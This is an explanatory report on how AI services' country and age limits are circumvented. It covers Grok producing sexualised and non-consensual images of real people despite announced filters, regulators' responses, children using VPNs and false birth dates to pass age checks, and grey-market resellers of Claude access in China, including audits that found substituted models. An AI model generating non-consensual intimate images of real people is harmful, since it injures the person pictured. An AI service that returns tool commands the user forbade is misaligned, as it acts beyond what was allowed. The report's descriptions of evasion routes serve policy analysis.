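The problem lasted beyond January. In June, Wired magazine reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine output on Grok.com. Dozens led to sexualised images or videos, some made without the subject's consent, Social Media Today reports. The links don't show how often Grok refused to make such content or where the users who made it were.

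### How much of the failure came from false locations

Very little of the evidence involves users faking their location, and a VPN would have made no difference in the following cases. The Verge tested Grok in the UK, where X said its country rule applied, and Grok still produced the images. The rule for editing photos was supposed to be the same everywhere, so a user's location should not have affected it. The announced limits did not cover Grok.com or the app.

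In Law Society Gazette's *X's Grok restrictions 'a smokescreen'* (2026), Rachel Morrogh, chief executive of the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre, said that users could easily get around the limits with VPNs and other privacy tools. Her assessment, which was not based on a reported test, is plausible for any rule that relies only on the IP address, but X's statement did not explain how it determined a user's country. No published test shows how many people used a VPN to obtain these images.

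Users may have had little reason to fake their location. A VPN helps only if Grok is more likely to fulfil a request from a country where the rule does not apply than the same request from a country where it does. If the rule worked perfectly, Grok would refuse every such request from a restricted country, and users there could succeed only with a VPN. If Grok's filters failed equally often in both places, a VPN would not help. To measure the difference, a tester would have to send identical requests from both kinds of country at about the same time. Reuters had reporters in the UK and the United States, but its published totals combine the two countries' results.

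If X repaired the filter for British users and left it off elsewhere, *a* would fall while *b* stayed the same, and a VPN would become more useful. So if a VPN makes little difference, that may be because the country rule isn't working, rather than because the rule is hard to get around.

Morrogh also objected that the rule depends on where the requester is, although the harm falls on the person in the photo. This problem remains even if Grok identifies every user's location correctly. Suppose a man in Norland, where such images are legal, finds a holiday photo of a woman in Sudland, where they are illegal, and asks Grok for a sexualised version without hiding his location. The rule would block the same request from someone in Sudland, but it allows his, and if he posts the result on X, her friends and colleagues in Sudland can see it.

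Removing images afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing their creation. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that even after X removed a post, the image file could remain available at its own web address.

### Ofcom and the limits on British users

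Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January under the UK's Online Safety Act. The regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

On 14 October, nine months into its investigation, Ofcom reported that it had finished gathering evidence and would now decide whether X had complied with its duties. It had examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X decided what to do about those reports. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will send the company a provisional decision, and X can respond before Ofcom makes a final one.

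The investigation covers X but not the separate Grok service. Ofcom says it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there because of gaps in the Act's coverage of chatbots, even though testers had found the most explicit output on Grok.com and in the app. Ofcom instead secured changes through talks with xAI. In January, xAI restricted generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing. It later blocked people with UK IP addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic images through Grok, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users.

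Ofcom credits the company with introducing these restrictions, but its statement gives no results from testing them. The January restrictions seem hard to reconcile with what Reuters found in the UK and the United States later that month. A VPN could get around the pornography limit, which Ofcom says applies to UK IP addresses. That limit is meant to keep children from seeing pornography, not to protect people whose photos others alter.

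### The European Commission and other authorities

The European Commission announced its investigation into X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to identify and reduce risks to their users. A platform can break this law by failing to assess a risk properly, and Vergnolle notes that X's risk reports had left Grok out. She regards the case as a test of whether Europe can enforce the rules it already has. The investigation was still open when she wrote on 3 December.

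By then, the Commission had fined only X and the shopping sites Temu and AliExpress under the Act, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. X's €120 million fine predates the Grok episode and concerns other matters, including the blue checkmarks on its accounts. In September, the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to have that fine annulled. ETV Bharat's *EU Vows To Defend Its Stand Against X* (2026) quotes a department official accusing the Commission of "regulatory overreach" against American companies. A penalty over Grok would probably meet the same objection.

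In the United States, California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January ordering X and Grok to stop generating non-consensual explicit images. Thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to xAI asking how it would prevent images of real people in revealing clothing. Brazil also opened an investigation, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026).

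### The EU's ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Companies may not put such systems on the EU market, and nobody may use them in the EU. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

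The ban also covers systems that weren't built to create this material. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not offer a system in the EU unless it has adequate technical safeguards against creating it, such as abuse detection. A general image generator like Grok could therefore break the law if its filters are too weak.

However, the EU ban covers fewer images than X promised to stop. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as covering realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. On that wording, the ban probably does not cover pictures of people in ordinary bikinis, although such pictures made up much of what Grok posted in January and X's announcement specifically named bikinis. Exactly what the ban covers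 may become clearer when the European Commission completes its guidelines, which it published in draft for comment until 8 January 2027.

The ban also leaves the location problem partly unresolved. If a provider applied its safeguards only to users who appear to be in the EU, someone in Paris could avoid them with a VPN. The law prohibits that use, but it is unclear whether regulators would consider the provider's safeguards adequate. Someone outside the EU could use a photo of a Parisian without a VPN, and a ban on systems offered or used in the EU does not clearly cover that case.

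National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in the week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. App stores can remove an app for all their users in a country, but this doesn't block websites that people open in a browser.

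### One limit for everyone, or one for each country

The case for a worldwide limit is strongest for photos of real people. Such a limit protects the person pictured wherever the requester is, and users can't get around it by changing their apparent location. It is also easier to check, because a tester in any country should get the same result.

Such a limit appears feasible. Reuters sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce images. These were relatively easy cases, since Reuters stated in many of the prompts that the person had not consented or that the aim was humiliation. The test doesn't show how well these chatbots would handle someone who claimed to have permission or didn't state their purpose.

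*The Grok Nudify Controversy Is Another Example of the Need* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) uses the episode to argue for international regulation. Without it, a limit will apply worldwide only if the company chooses to adopt one or if one government's rules reach far beyond its borders.

The main argument for national limits is that countries disagree about pornography. Indonesia and Malaysia objected to pornographic material in general, including images that adults elsewhere may lawfully make and view. If X had applied their standard to everyone, it would have removed material that legislatures in other countries had decided to allow. A company that sets one worldwide standard must choose whose law to follow or make up its own. Musk called the efforts to stop the images an "excuse for censorship", which is an objection to having any limits, but X itself announced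 a worldwide limit for edited photos.

Consent makes a worldwide rule harder to write. In the Reuters test, reporters submitted photos of themselves and each other and said that the subjects had not agreed, which Grok could not verify. A user could just as easily claim consent that nobody had given. If the filter accepted that claim, users could get around it with a false statement, much as they can get around a country rule with a false location. X's ban on edits avoids the problem by refusing everyone, including people who want a revealing picture of themselves. That restriction seems reasonable because it protects people who never agreed to take part. For sexual images of children, consent is irrelevant.

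National limits are easier to defend for adult material that shows no real person. If a man in a strict country uses a VPN to generate a picture of an imaginary woman, he has evaded his own country's rule but has not misused anyone's photo. Providers could keep country rules for that material and apply one worldwide rule to photos of real people. They would still have to enforce the worldwide rule on every version of the service, which X and xAI failed to do in January.

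## Age limits on chatbots and the use of VPNs

Providers also limit what their chatbots will do for children. They may ask for a birth date, estimate the user's age from behaviour, or check an identity document or the user's face. They then apply stricter filters to minors' accounts or remove functions from them. A VPN changes only where the user appears to be, so it gets around an age limit only if the limit doesn't apply in every country.

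If the age limit varies by location, a VPN can work as it did for the betting tips in Sudland, even if the provider knows the user's age. If the limit is the same everywhere, a child has to mislead the provider about her age instead.

### How a provider decides who is a child

The cheapest age check is self-declaration, in which the user types a birth date or ticks a box. Ofcom does not accept it as "highly effective", the standard British law sets for keeping children away from pornography and some other harmful material. A false date works from any country, so a VPN matters only where the provider asks for the user's age in some places and not others, as when Italy required OpenAI to ask.

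OpenAI also estimates users' ages from their behaviour. *Our approach to age prediction* lists the signals its model uses: how long the account has existed, when its user is usually active, how usage changes over time, and the age the user gave. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. The system can apply ChatGPT's teen protections to an account even if its owner entered an adult birth date. OpenAI does not list location as a signal, so a VPN leaves most of the evidence unchanged.

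Any such estimate mistakes some adults for minors and some minors for adults. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that the model catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of adults. It would flag 80 minors and 45 adults, so more than a third of the flagged accounts would belong to adults, even though the model classified 95% of adults correctly. Because of such errors, OpenAI needs an appeal route. An adult whom the model has placed under 18 can restore full access by taking a selfie for Persona, an identity-verification company.

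Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) repeats the British regulator's "serious doubts" about some models that infer age from behaviour, and concludes that these models may have missed large numbers of children on some social media services. Ofcom wants services to replace or supplement the models unless they can show reliable evidence that the models work. The social media companies argued that asking every teenager for a document would mean collecting far more personal data than the risk justified. Ofcom did not test ChatGPT, whose model may do better or worse.

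A VPN cannot alter the evidence used in document and face checks, but the checks can still fail if a child borrows an adult's document or account. Many services check only once, so an account that an adult has verified stays open to whoever uses it later. The Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for companies that sell these checks, told Ofcom that fake documents and manipulated images usually succeed only where a service has weakened its safeguards. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, but Ofcom did find services that checked faces or photo ID without confirming that a live person was in front of the camera.

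Some providers remove a function for minors altogether. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. The company then does not have to filter those conversations, but the restriction is only as reliable as its method of identifying minors. A VPN would help a teenager get around the restriction only if the company applied it, or checked ages, in some countries and not others.

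### What happened to VPN use in the UK

Since 25 July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography and certain other harmful material to use highly effective age checks for users in the UK. A website that runs the check only for British visitors may let in someone who appears to be elsewhere. Ofcom counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

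Demand for VPNs rose as soon as the UK's age verification rules took effect. In TechRadar's *VPN demand skyrockets in the UK as age verification checks are enforced* (2025), one VPN company said its sign-ups began to climb at midnight that day and jumped again at 9 am. The timing makes the law the obvious cause, though one company's sign-ups can't show the size of the increase across the country. Compare the Cloud's *UK age verification law drove VPN downloads above 800,000 a month* gives a broader count by the research outlet Cybernews, with over two million downloads in August 2025 and close to 800,000 a month by April 2026. Downloads may exceed the number of users, since one person may download a second copy or never open the app again.

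Ofcom's estimates of daily VPN users come closer to measuring use, but the regulator has since revised them. Its earlier figures, reported by The Independent, rose from about 650,000 before 25 July to over 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to 900,000 by November. In July 2026, Ofcom switched to a different data supplier and put the number at 2.2 million, up from 1.2 million before the checks began. On the new figures, the rise of about 80% has lasted.

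The two suppliers' estimates for the period before the law differ almost twofold, although Ofcom describes the earlier supplier's numbers as "slightly lower". Neither supplier counts people directly. An Ofcom spokesperson told ISPreview that the earlier supplier trained models on several data sources to estimate use. The newer figures cover only phone apps, not VPNs on computers. The evidence for a sharp rise in the summer of 2025 is strong, but the number of users and how many of them kept using VPNs are much less certain.

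These counts don't record users' ages or reasons for using a VPN. Researchers from Edinburgh, Newcastle and Durham universities looked for motives in online discussions, according to *Kontrole wieku miały zwiększyć bezpieczeństwo dzieci. Skutek jest inny* (2026), a report by the Polish technology site Spider's Web. In the eight weeks after the checks began, UK Google searches about VPNs were 147% higher than earlier trends predicted. On Reddit, many people objected to giving identity documents or face scans to private companies. One participant in Ofcom's research said "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website". VPN use by adults who avoid the checks for this reason doesn't show that the checks fail to stop children.

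Data on visits to pornography sites are also hard to interpret. Estimated daily visitors to about 21,000 adult services fell by roughly a third after the checks began. The data miss anyone who connected to a VPN before visiting, so some of the apparent fall may be people who kept watching through one. But in a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, 47% of adults said they had cut down on pornography.

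### What children report

Surveys are the only direct evidence on children. Four questions about VPNs and age limits produced four different answers:

| Survey | Ages and place | What the child reported | Share of all children surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, March 2026 | 11–17, Great Britain | Using a VPN in the past six months for content or features meant for older people | 5% |
| BMG Research, May 2026 | 11–17, UK | Using a VPN to reach age-restricted websites, apps or games | 7% |
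| BMG Research, May 2026 | 11–17, UK | Using settings or tools that change the apparent country to get past an age check | 10% |
| Youth Endowment Fund, May–July 2026 | 13–17, England and Wales | Using a VPN to get past age checks | 12% |

The government commissioned BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey of 2,299 children. The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, surveyed 9,988 children. The figures cited here for that survey come from Gândul's *Unul din trei adolescenți din Marea Britanie a ocolit verificările de vârstă*, a Romanian news report.

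Much of the spread comes from differences between the surveys. Ofcom asked only about the past six months, and the Youth Endowment Fund left out 11- and 12-year-olds, who use VPNs least. BMG left the word "VPN" out of the question behind the 10% to avoid teaching children a method, so some children may have counted a change to their device's region settings. Four per cent of children chose that answer even though they had not said earlier that they had ever used a VPN. They may have misunderstood one of the questions, or admitted more once the survey reminded them their answers were private. Ofcom warns that children may hide such behaviour from researchers, so the true figure could be higher than its 5%.

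In an Ofcom survey in February 2026, 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds said they had used a VPN at some time, compared with 31% in BMG's survey. The Ofcom survey seems to have covered only people who said they had looked at pornography online. If so, its figure does not describe teenagers in general.

Children most often get past age checks by pretending to be older, rather than by using a VPN. In BMG's survey, 39% of children had got past at least one check, and 24% of all children had done so this way, usually with a false birth date. More than half had chosen a website, app or game because it had no check or an easy one. Ofcom found that almost half of the pornography services children visit have no age checks, so many children do not need a VPN to reach them.

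None of this evidence measures chatbot use. Ofcom's report covers pornography, social media and dating services. BMG asked children which services they were trying to reach, including games, messaging apps, shopping, social media and adult content, but reported no category for AI chatbots. A child who installed a VPN for a pornography site might also leave it on when using ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's age prediction would still use the account's history. The findings about false birth dates and borrowed accounts probably apply better to chatbots than the VPN findings do, because those methods mislead a provider about age wherever the user is.

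### Britain's planned rules for chatbots

Most of the chatbots that British children use already fall under the Online Safety Act, according to *Growing up in the online world* (DSIT, 2026), the UK technology department's response to a public consultation. These services must act against illegal content and against some legal content that harms children, such as instructions for eating disorders. The government has taken powers to make the remaining chatbots deal with illegal content too.

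In June and July 2026, it announced further limits for under-18s:

- Services that mainly offer sexualised chatbots must keep them out.
- Other chatbots must not offer them features for sexually explicit conversation or role-play.
- Chatbots must make them take regular breaks, at intervals that the government will set with expert advice.
- Chatbots that give children harmful mental health advice will face action, which could include a ban on children using particular services.

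Chatbots that businesses typically use for customer service will be exempt from the new rules, and later regulations will define which services are covered. The government plans to regulate social media first. Mondaq's *Children's Online Safety* (2026) reports that in September ministers still expected to lay regulations by the end of the year for a ban on under-16s using social media, and to bring the ban into force in spring 2027. The government promised its other regulations by July 2027, so the chatbot rules may not apply until the middle of 2027 or later.

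Those rules could make VPNs more useful to British teenagers. If a provider withdrew sexual role-play from minors only in the UK, a 16-year-old could try to use a VPN to reach the version offered elsewhere. This wouldn't work with a provider that already withdraws it from minors worldwide. A provider could also link the limit to the account, so that it still applied when a user it had identified as a British minor appeared to be abroad. British families who moved away would then need a way to change the account's country.

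### Whether to restrict VPNs by age

The British government spent much of 2026 deciding whether to limit children's access to VPNs. On 2 March, it sought powers for "age-restricting or limiting children's use of VPNs", according to Parallel Parliament's *"Growing up in the Online World" Consultation* (2026), and Parliament passed the bill that contained them. In July, the government announced that it would not use the powers for now, saying "We will not ban or age-gate VPNs." Instead, it asked Ofcom to study how services could detect VPN connections and stop children from using them to avoid safeguards. It also asked VPN companies to make their products harder for children to get without a parent's consent, and kept open the option of further action.

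*The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan* (Stan, 2026) attributes the decision to the government's finding that children use VPNs for privacy rather than to avoid age checks. In BMG's results, privacy was the most common reason, given by 30% of child VPN users, but children could choose several reasons and 22% wanted to reach age-restricted websites, apps or games. A stronger reason for the government's decision is that restricting VPNs would not affect the more common ways around an age check.

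The decision may not be final. Phelps reports in *UK government says it is exploring credit card checks for VPN users* that the culture department told a House of Lords committee in November that it was "not pursuing age restrictions" on VPNs but was exploring verification by credit card. Only adults can hold credit cards in the UK, so a compulsory card check would be an age restriction in practice. BMG found that a parent pays for 43% of the VPNs that children use, while 36% are free. Parents who already pay could easily pass a card check for their child. Children on free services would lose access only if those services ran the check, and they could switch to one that did not.

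Child-safety organisations do not all want VPN limits. The NSPCC, a large British children's charity, told the government that a ban would take away children's control over their privacy "without making children meaningfully safer". Internet Matters, which advises parents on online safety, reported that a small number of children use VPNs to bypass age checks, sometimes with a parent's help. Jeremy Miles, who heads the Youth Endowment Fund, thinks that age limits could reduce children's exposure to harmful content but that many teenagers find ways around them. That is a reason for stronger checks at least as much as for limits on VPNs.

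Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, argued that age limits would weaken privacy and security for everyone who uses a VPN, because adults would also have to prove their age. It proposed parental controls, better teaching of digital skills and stricter enforcement against platforms. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, goes further, arguing in Jones's *Lawmakers Can’t Ban VPNs No Matter How Hard They Try* (2026) that age verification policies are really about identity. A system could in principle confirm that someone is over 18 without revealing a name, so his objection applies most strongly to checks that collect documents or card details.

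VPN companies, which could lose customers, make similar arguments. Kape Technologies, which owns several VPN services, warned the government of compliance costs and new security weaknesses. Carl Dong, the head of another VPN company, told Jones that restrictions would push casual users from audited services to free ones that sell their data. BMG's survey makes that risk plausible for children, since 64% of those who set up a VPN by themselves already use a free one. Dong also thinks a ban would fail because people can cheaply run their own VPN. Determined adults may do that, but many 12-year-olds would probably give up sooner, since about half of the 11- and 12-year-olds who use a VPN had help setting it up.

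Governments can also put the duty on the website. Jones reports that Utah tried to make adult sites potentially liable when minors use VPNs to get past their age checks. A site that cannot tell a teenager in Utah from an adult in another state may then have to check every visitor's age or turn away every VPN user. A chatbot provider with user accounts can instead tie identity checks to the account. TechRadar's *Three years after the Online Safety Act* observes that VPNs are unlikely to defeat such checks, because they stay with the account when the apparent location changes.

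## Unofficial resellers of model access

Account checks do not screen a reseller's customers, because only the reseller has to pass them. The best-documented resale is of American models, especially Anthropic's Claude, to people in mainland China, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not offer their models.

Some resellers sell whole accounts. Others run what Chinese developers call a "transfer station", a server outside China that forwards many customers' requests through the reseller's accounts and returns the answers. Qian (2026) explains in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that customers pay in yuan through a Chinese payment app and need neither a VPN nor a foreign bank card.

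### Who takes part

Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a supply chain in which most people do only one or two jobs and never deal with the rest. Suppliers collect accounts in bulk, along with the phone numbers, payment cards and identity documents needed to open them. The operator of a transfer station matches customers to accounts and replaces accounts that the provider closes. The customers include programmers, companies, professors, students and smaller resellers who repackage the access. If a provider shuts out one operator, the suppliers and customers remain, and a new operator can soon take over.

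Some suppliers recruit people in countries that Anthropic serves. Cheng, in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, interviewed a 24-year-old Indonesian who earned 16,000 rupiah, about a dollar, for opening an account and buying a subscription with a card that the brokers supplied. A student received slightly more for each person she recruited. Neither knew who would use the accounts. One broker already had a network of people who passed identity checks for customers of cryptocurrency exchanges, and he used mostly the same people for Claude.

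Other resellers use shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud business, according to a South Korean newspaper's report relayed in DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused companies that are more than half owned by businesses from excluded regions, wherever they operate, so such a reseller has to hide its owners as well as its customers.

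The trade also breaks Chinese rules, which require AI services to register and pass a security assessment. According to Qian, the authorities have little interest in stopping developers from using American models, and most small operators escape punishment. Larger businesses face a greater risk of being punished.

Companies such as OpenRouter also give customers access to many models through one connection. They have agreements with the providers and disclose where requests go, so they are not unofficial resellers.

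### Why buyers use them

People in China use transfer stations to get around the country block on Claude, and also because they then don't need a Claude account that Anthropic could ban. For other services, a VPN is often enough to get around a country block. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a Wired article from June 2026, reports that people in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account with a VPN, a foreign phone number and an international payment method. Anthropic bans accounts that it suspects of having Chinese users, and many people who took the same precautions have lost their Claude accounts.

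For some buyers, the quality of the model is worth the trouble. Xiaopai Liu, who runs a small company that makes an image generator, told Cheng that an OpenAI model used to leave him with about five unsolved problems a week, while Claude left him with one. He needs six or seven top-tier subscriptions to cover his usage and has lost nearly 20 accounts to bans. In November 2026, he added three Gemini accounts after a new Gemini model explained a fault that Claude had missed. Google does not offer Gemini in mainland China either.

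Buyers have little protection, since Anthropic can hardly help customers it has excluded. Macheng Shen, an independent AI researcher, paid a reseller 1,250 yuan (about $190) for a Claude account. When he tried to sign in, the password to the linked Google account had already changed, and he never got access to Claude. He was still waiting for his refund when Cheng's article appeared.

Price attracts buyers too. Providers charge software developers by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Qian found that a dollar's worth of Claude tokens usually sold for 1 yuan, or about 15 cents, and put the general range at 70–90% below the official price. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026), published by a security company, ranks 49 resellers by their median discount, and the cheapest offers 97.8%. One package was advertised as $3,333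 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about 2 cents on the dollar. These are all advertised prices, and buyers may not receive what they were promised.

### How the price can fall below the official one

A reseller can undercut the provider if it gets its supply for less than the official price per token. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI about Qian's report, lists free credits for new accounts, other customers' unused quotas, and student or corporate discounts as sources of cheaper access. Some accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards, so the cardholder or the provider bears the cost.

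Subscriptions are another source, because providers set a flat fee expecting most subscribers not to use their full allowance. If a subscription costs $100 a month and its full allowance would cost $1,000 at the per-token price, a reseller who shares it among enough customers to use all of it could charge 15% of the official price, take in $150 and make a profit. The provider loses the margin it expected from light users.

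Resellers may also make money by sending requests for an expensive model to a cheaper one, or by keeping customers' prompts and answers and selling them. Buyers can use these logs to train other models, which connects the resale trade to the use of false accounts to copy Claude. The evidence on log sales is thin. Qian writes only that logs may have become a commodity, and the DeepLearning.AI article cautions that her report rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

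Customers can also get a high bill despite a low price per token. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, sent identical requests to 20 intermediaries and to the official services. Five intermediaries reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the provider did. If a reseller offers 80% off but adds 4,200 tokens to a request of 1,000, the customer pays for 5,200 tokens at a fifth of the price, which costs slightly more than buying 1,000 from the provider. The extra tokens may be text that the intermediary adds to each request or an invented count, and customers see only the total.

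### How large the trade is

No one has a reliable count of resellers or their customers. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sold access to Claude. That figure comes from one occupant, and the building is in Haidian, a district full of universities and technology companies. The South Korean report that DT Next relays puts the number of resellers in China in the tens of thousands, without a stated method. Lenhard's list of 49 covers only the resellers he tracks.

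In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic attributes 5–7% of its revenue from January to September 2026 to customers it later found to have broken its rules, according to Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026). The Russian newspaper applied those percentages to total revenue of $33.242 billion to get $1.66–2.33 billion. That sum may include customers who broke rules unrelated to resale, and it leaves out resellers Anthropic has not caught. It also covers only what violators paid Anthropic, which may differ from what their own customers paid them. The trade clearly extends beyond a few hobbyists, but its size could be well above or below this range.

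### How researchers found 17 services in 187 papers

Some customers are scientists, and their published code shows which services they use. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, most of them at the German cybersecurity research centre CISPA, used this code to identify resellers and then tested whether they deliver the models they advertise. The team calls these services "shadow APIs" and counted only those that sold access to proprietary models through their own credentials, served regions that the provider excludes, and did not publish where they sent requests.

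The search began with papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, ICLR (machine learning) and ACL (language processing). Of 2,113 papers with public code, 92 had projects that called a hosted language model, and 21 of those (23%) used a shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same web addresses, looked for more resellers in those projects, and repeated the search until it found no new ones.

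This produced 17 services and 187 papers with code that connected to them. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted. A reseller's address in a paper's code does not show which of the published results came through that reseller, so the 187 papers do not necessarily contain wrong results.

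Zhang and colleagues class 15 of the 17 services as run by individuals without a verifiable identity, although a laboratory at a Chinese university had set up one of the 15 and marked some of its models as coming from "unknown sources". Four services had closed by the time the team revised the paper.

### Which services and models the audit tested

Zhang and colleagues tested three services in depth, which they labelled A, E and H. All three were open to the public and popular, judged by the citations and GitHub stars of the projects that used them. Each sold models from all three families in the study: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models.

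The team chose eight widely used models from these families and tested each at three services, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as sold by one service). Between September and December 2025, they sent the same test questions to each endpoint and to the official service, ran each test three times, and averaged the results.

| Result | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
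| Average loss of accuracy in maths and science, in percentage points | 9.8 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Average loss of accuracy in medicine and law, in percentage points | 17.0 | 15.7 | 14.8 |
| Endpoints that matched a different model from the one advertised | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

### Accuracy

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest losses. On MedQA, which has 1,273 questions modelled on American medical licensing exams, it answered 83.82% correctly through Google and about 37% through each reseller. On a legal reasoning test, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers. It accounts for roughly 90% or more of the average loss in medicine and law at every reseller.

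Other endpoints came much closer to the original. GPT-5 mini scored 79% on MedQA through OpenAI and between 78% and 80% through the resellers. Service A did badly on models that reason at length before they answer. On a competition maths test, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 points through Service A and DeepSeek's reasoning model lost 39.

In a separate identity test, the endpoint's answers matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, so substitution does not obviously explain the result for that model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers used the real model but switched off or reduced its reasoning to save money. That may be only part of the explanation, because DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, which does not reason at length, scored 73% on the same questions through its official service.

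The three resellers also failed to almost the same degree. Each reseller and Google's service were either both right or both wrong on 49.57% to 49.65% of the MedQA questions. The resellers may share a supplier, or the trouble may arise when they translate requests between companies' formats, which would involve no dishonesty. The paper acknowledges that accuracy scores alone cannot identify the cause.

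### Harmful answers

The team also sent each service harmful requests disguised by four published methods, and had a separate model score how harmful the answers were, with higher scores for more harmful answers. The results moved in both directions:

| Model and test set | Official service | Resellers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100 requests | 0.90 | 0.67–0.68 at all three |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50 requests | 0.95 | About 0.82 at all three |
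| GPT-5 mini, 100 requests | 0.02 | 0.04 at service A |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 requests | 0.01 | 0.05 at service A |

Each row shows the result for one method of disguise. The gap between the official score of 0.01 and a reseller's 0.05 is fivefold, but over 50 requests it equals about two fully harmful answers. The drop in Gemini's score is larger and appeared at every reseller, but the resold model was not necessarily safer. The scoring model also checked whether an answer was valid, so a model that had lost half its accuracy on medical questions might also give poor answers to harmful ones.

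Either error could mislead safety researchers. A study that tests Gemini through one of these resellers could understate the risk from Google's model, and a study that tests GPT-5 mini this way could report that an attack works when it fails on OpenAI's own service.

### Which model answered

Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprint test to identify the model behind each endpoint. They sent a fixed set of questions and measured how far the answers were from those of 60 known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) were closest to a model other than the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but at a much greater distance than the official service did.

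Six of the 11 mismatches look like cheaper or weaker replacements. Service H's GPT-4o mini resembled a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two services seemed to sell DeepSeek's ordinary chat model as its reasoning model. In four others, the closest match was a related model at least as capable as the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. The remaining endpoint resembled an older version of the advertised DeepSeek model.

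The method seems accurate enough to support the overall finding. The team built six endpoints, three that served the advertised model and three that served a substitute, and the test wrongly flagged an endpoint serving the advertised model in 3% of decisions. At that rate, it should wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 endpoints on average. A second test, which checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source, found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons.

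It is less reliable at identifying the replacement, since it can only pick the closest of its 60 models. For GPT-5 at services A and E, the closest was GLM-4 9B, a small open-weight model, but the match was poor. These endpoints' accuracy on competition maths also fell by only 2 to 8 points, when a model that small should have done far worse. They differed from OpenAI's GPT-5 in some way, but they probably weren't running GLM-4.

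Zhang and colleagues set clear limits on their claims:

- The measurements apply to 24 endpoints at three services during a few months of 2025. They do not cover the other 14 services, and resellers can change suppliers without notice.
- A fingerprint that matches another model is evidence of substitution, but it does not prove which model ran.
- A "deceptive model claim", in the paper's terms, is a mismatch between the name on sale and the evidence. It does not establish that the seller intended to deceive.
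- An endpoint that passes every test may still use a substitute that imitates the original closely.

The limit on intent matters because a reseller may not know what it is selling. Service E bought from more than 54 suppliers and labelled some of their offerings unstable, distilled or of undisclosed origin. The researchers tested the offerings it labelled official.

### A newer test, and why buyers cannot check

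The models in that audit are now old, but the newer study by Wu and colleagues covered GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It compared intermediaries' answers to knowledge questions with the official ones. The answers differed at seven of the ten intermediaries that charged less than the provider, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap this large between the groups would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy, but 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out. A low price is probably a warning sign, but a high price doesn't guarantee that the answers will match the official ones.

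Wu and colleagues sent their requests from the United States and chose services with English websites that accept cards or PayPal, so their sample does not represent the Chinese market. When they repeated the tests 11–18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of service and model had gained or lost a flag. In the first round, four services returned commands for outside software tools even though the researchers had told the model not to use any. A program that runs such commands automatically could do something the customer had ruled out.

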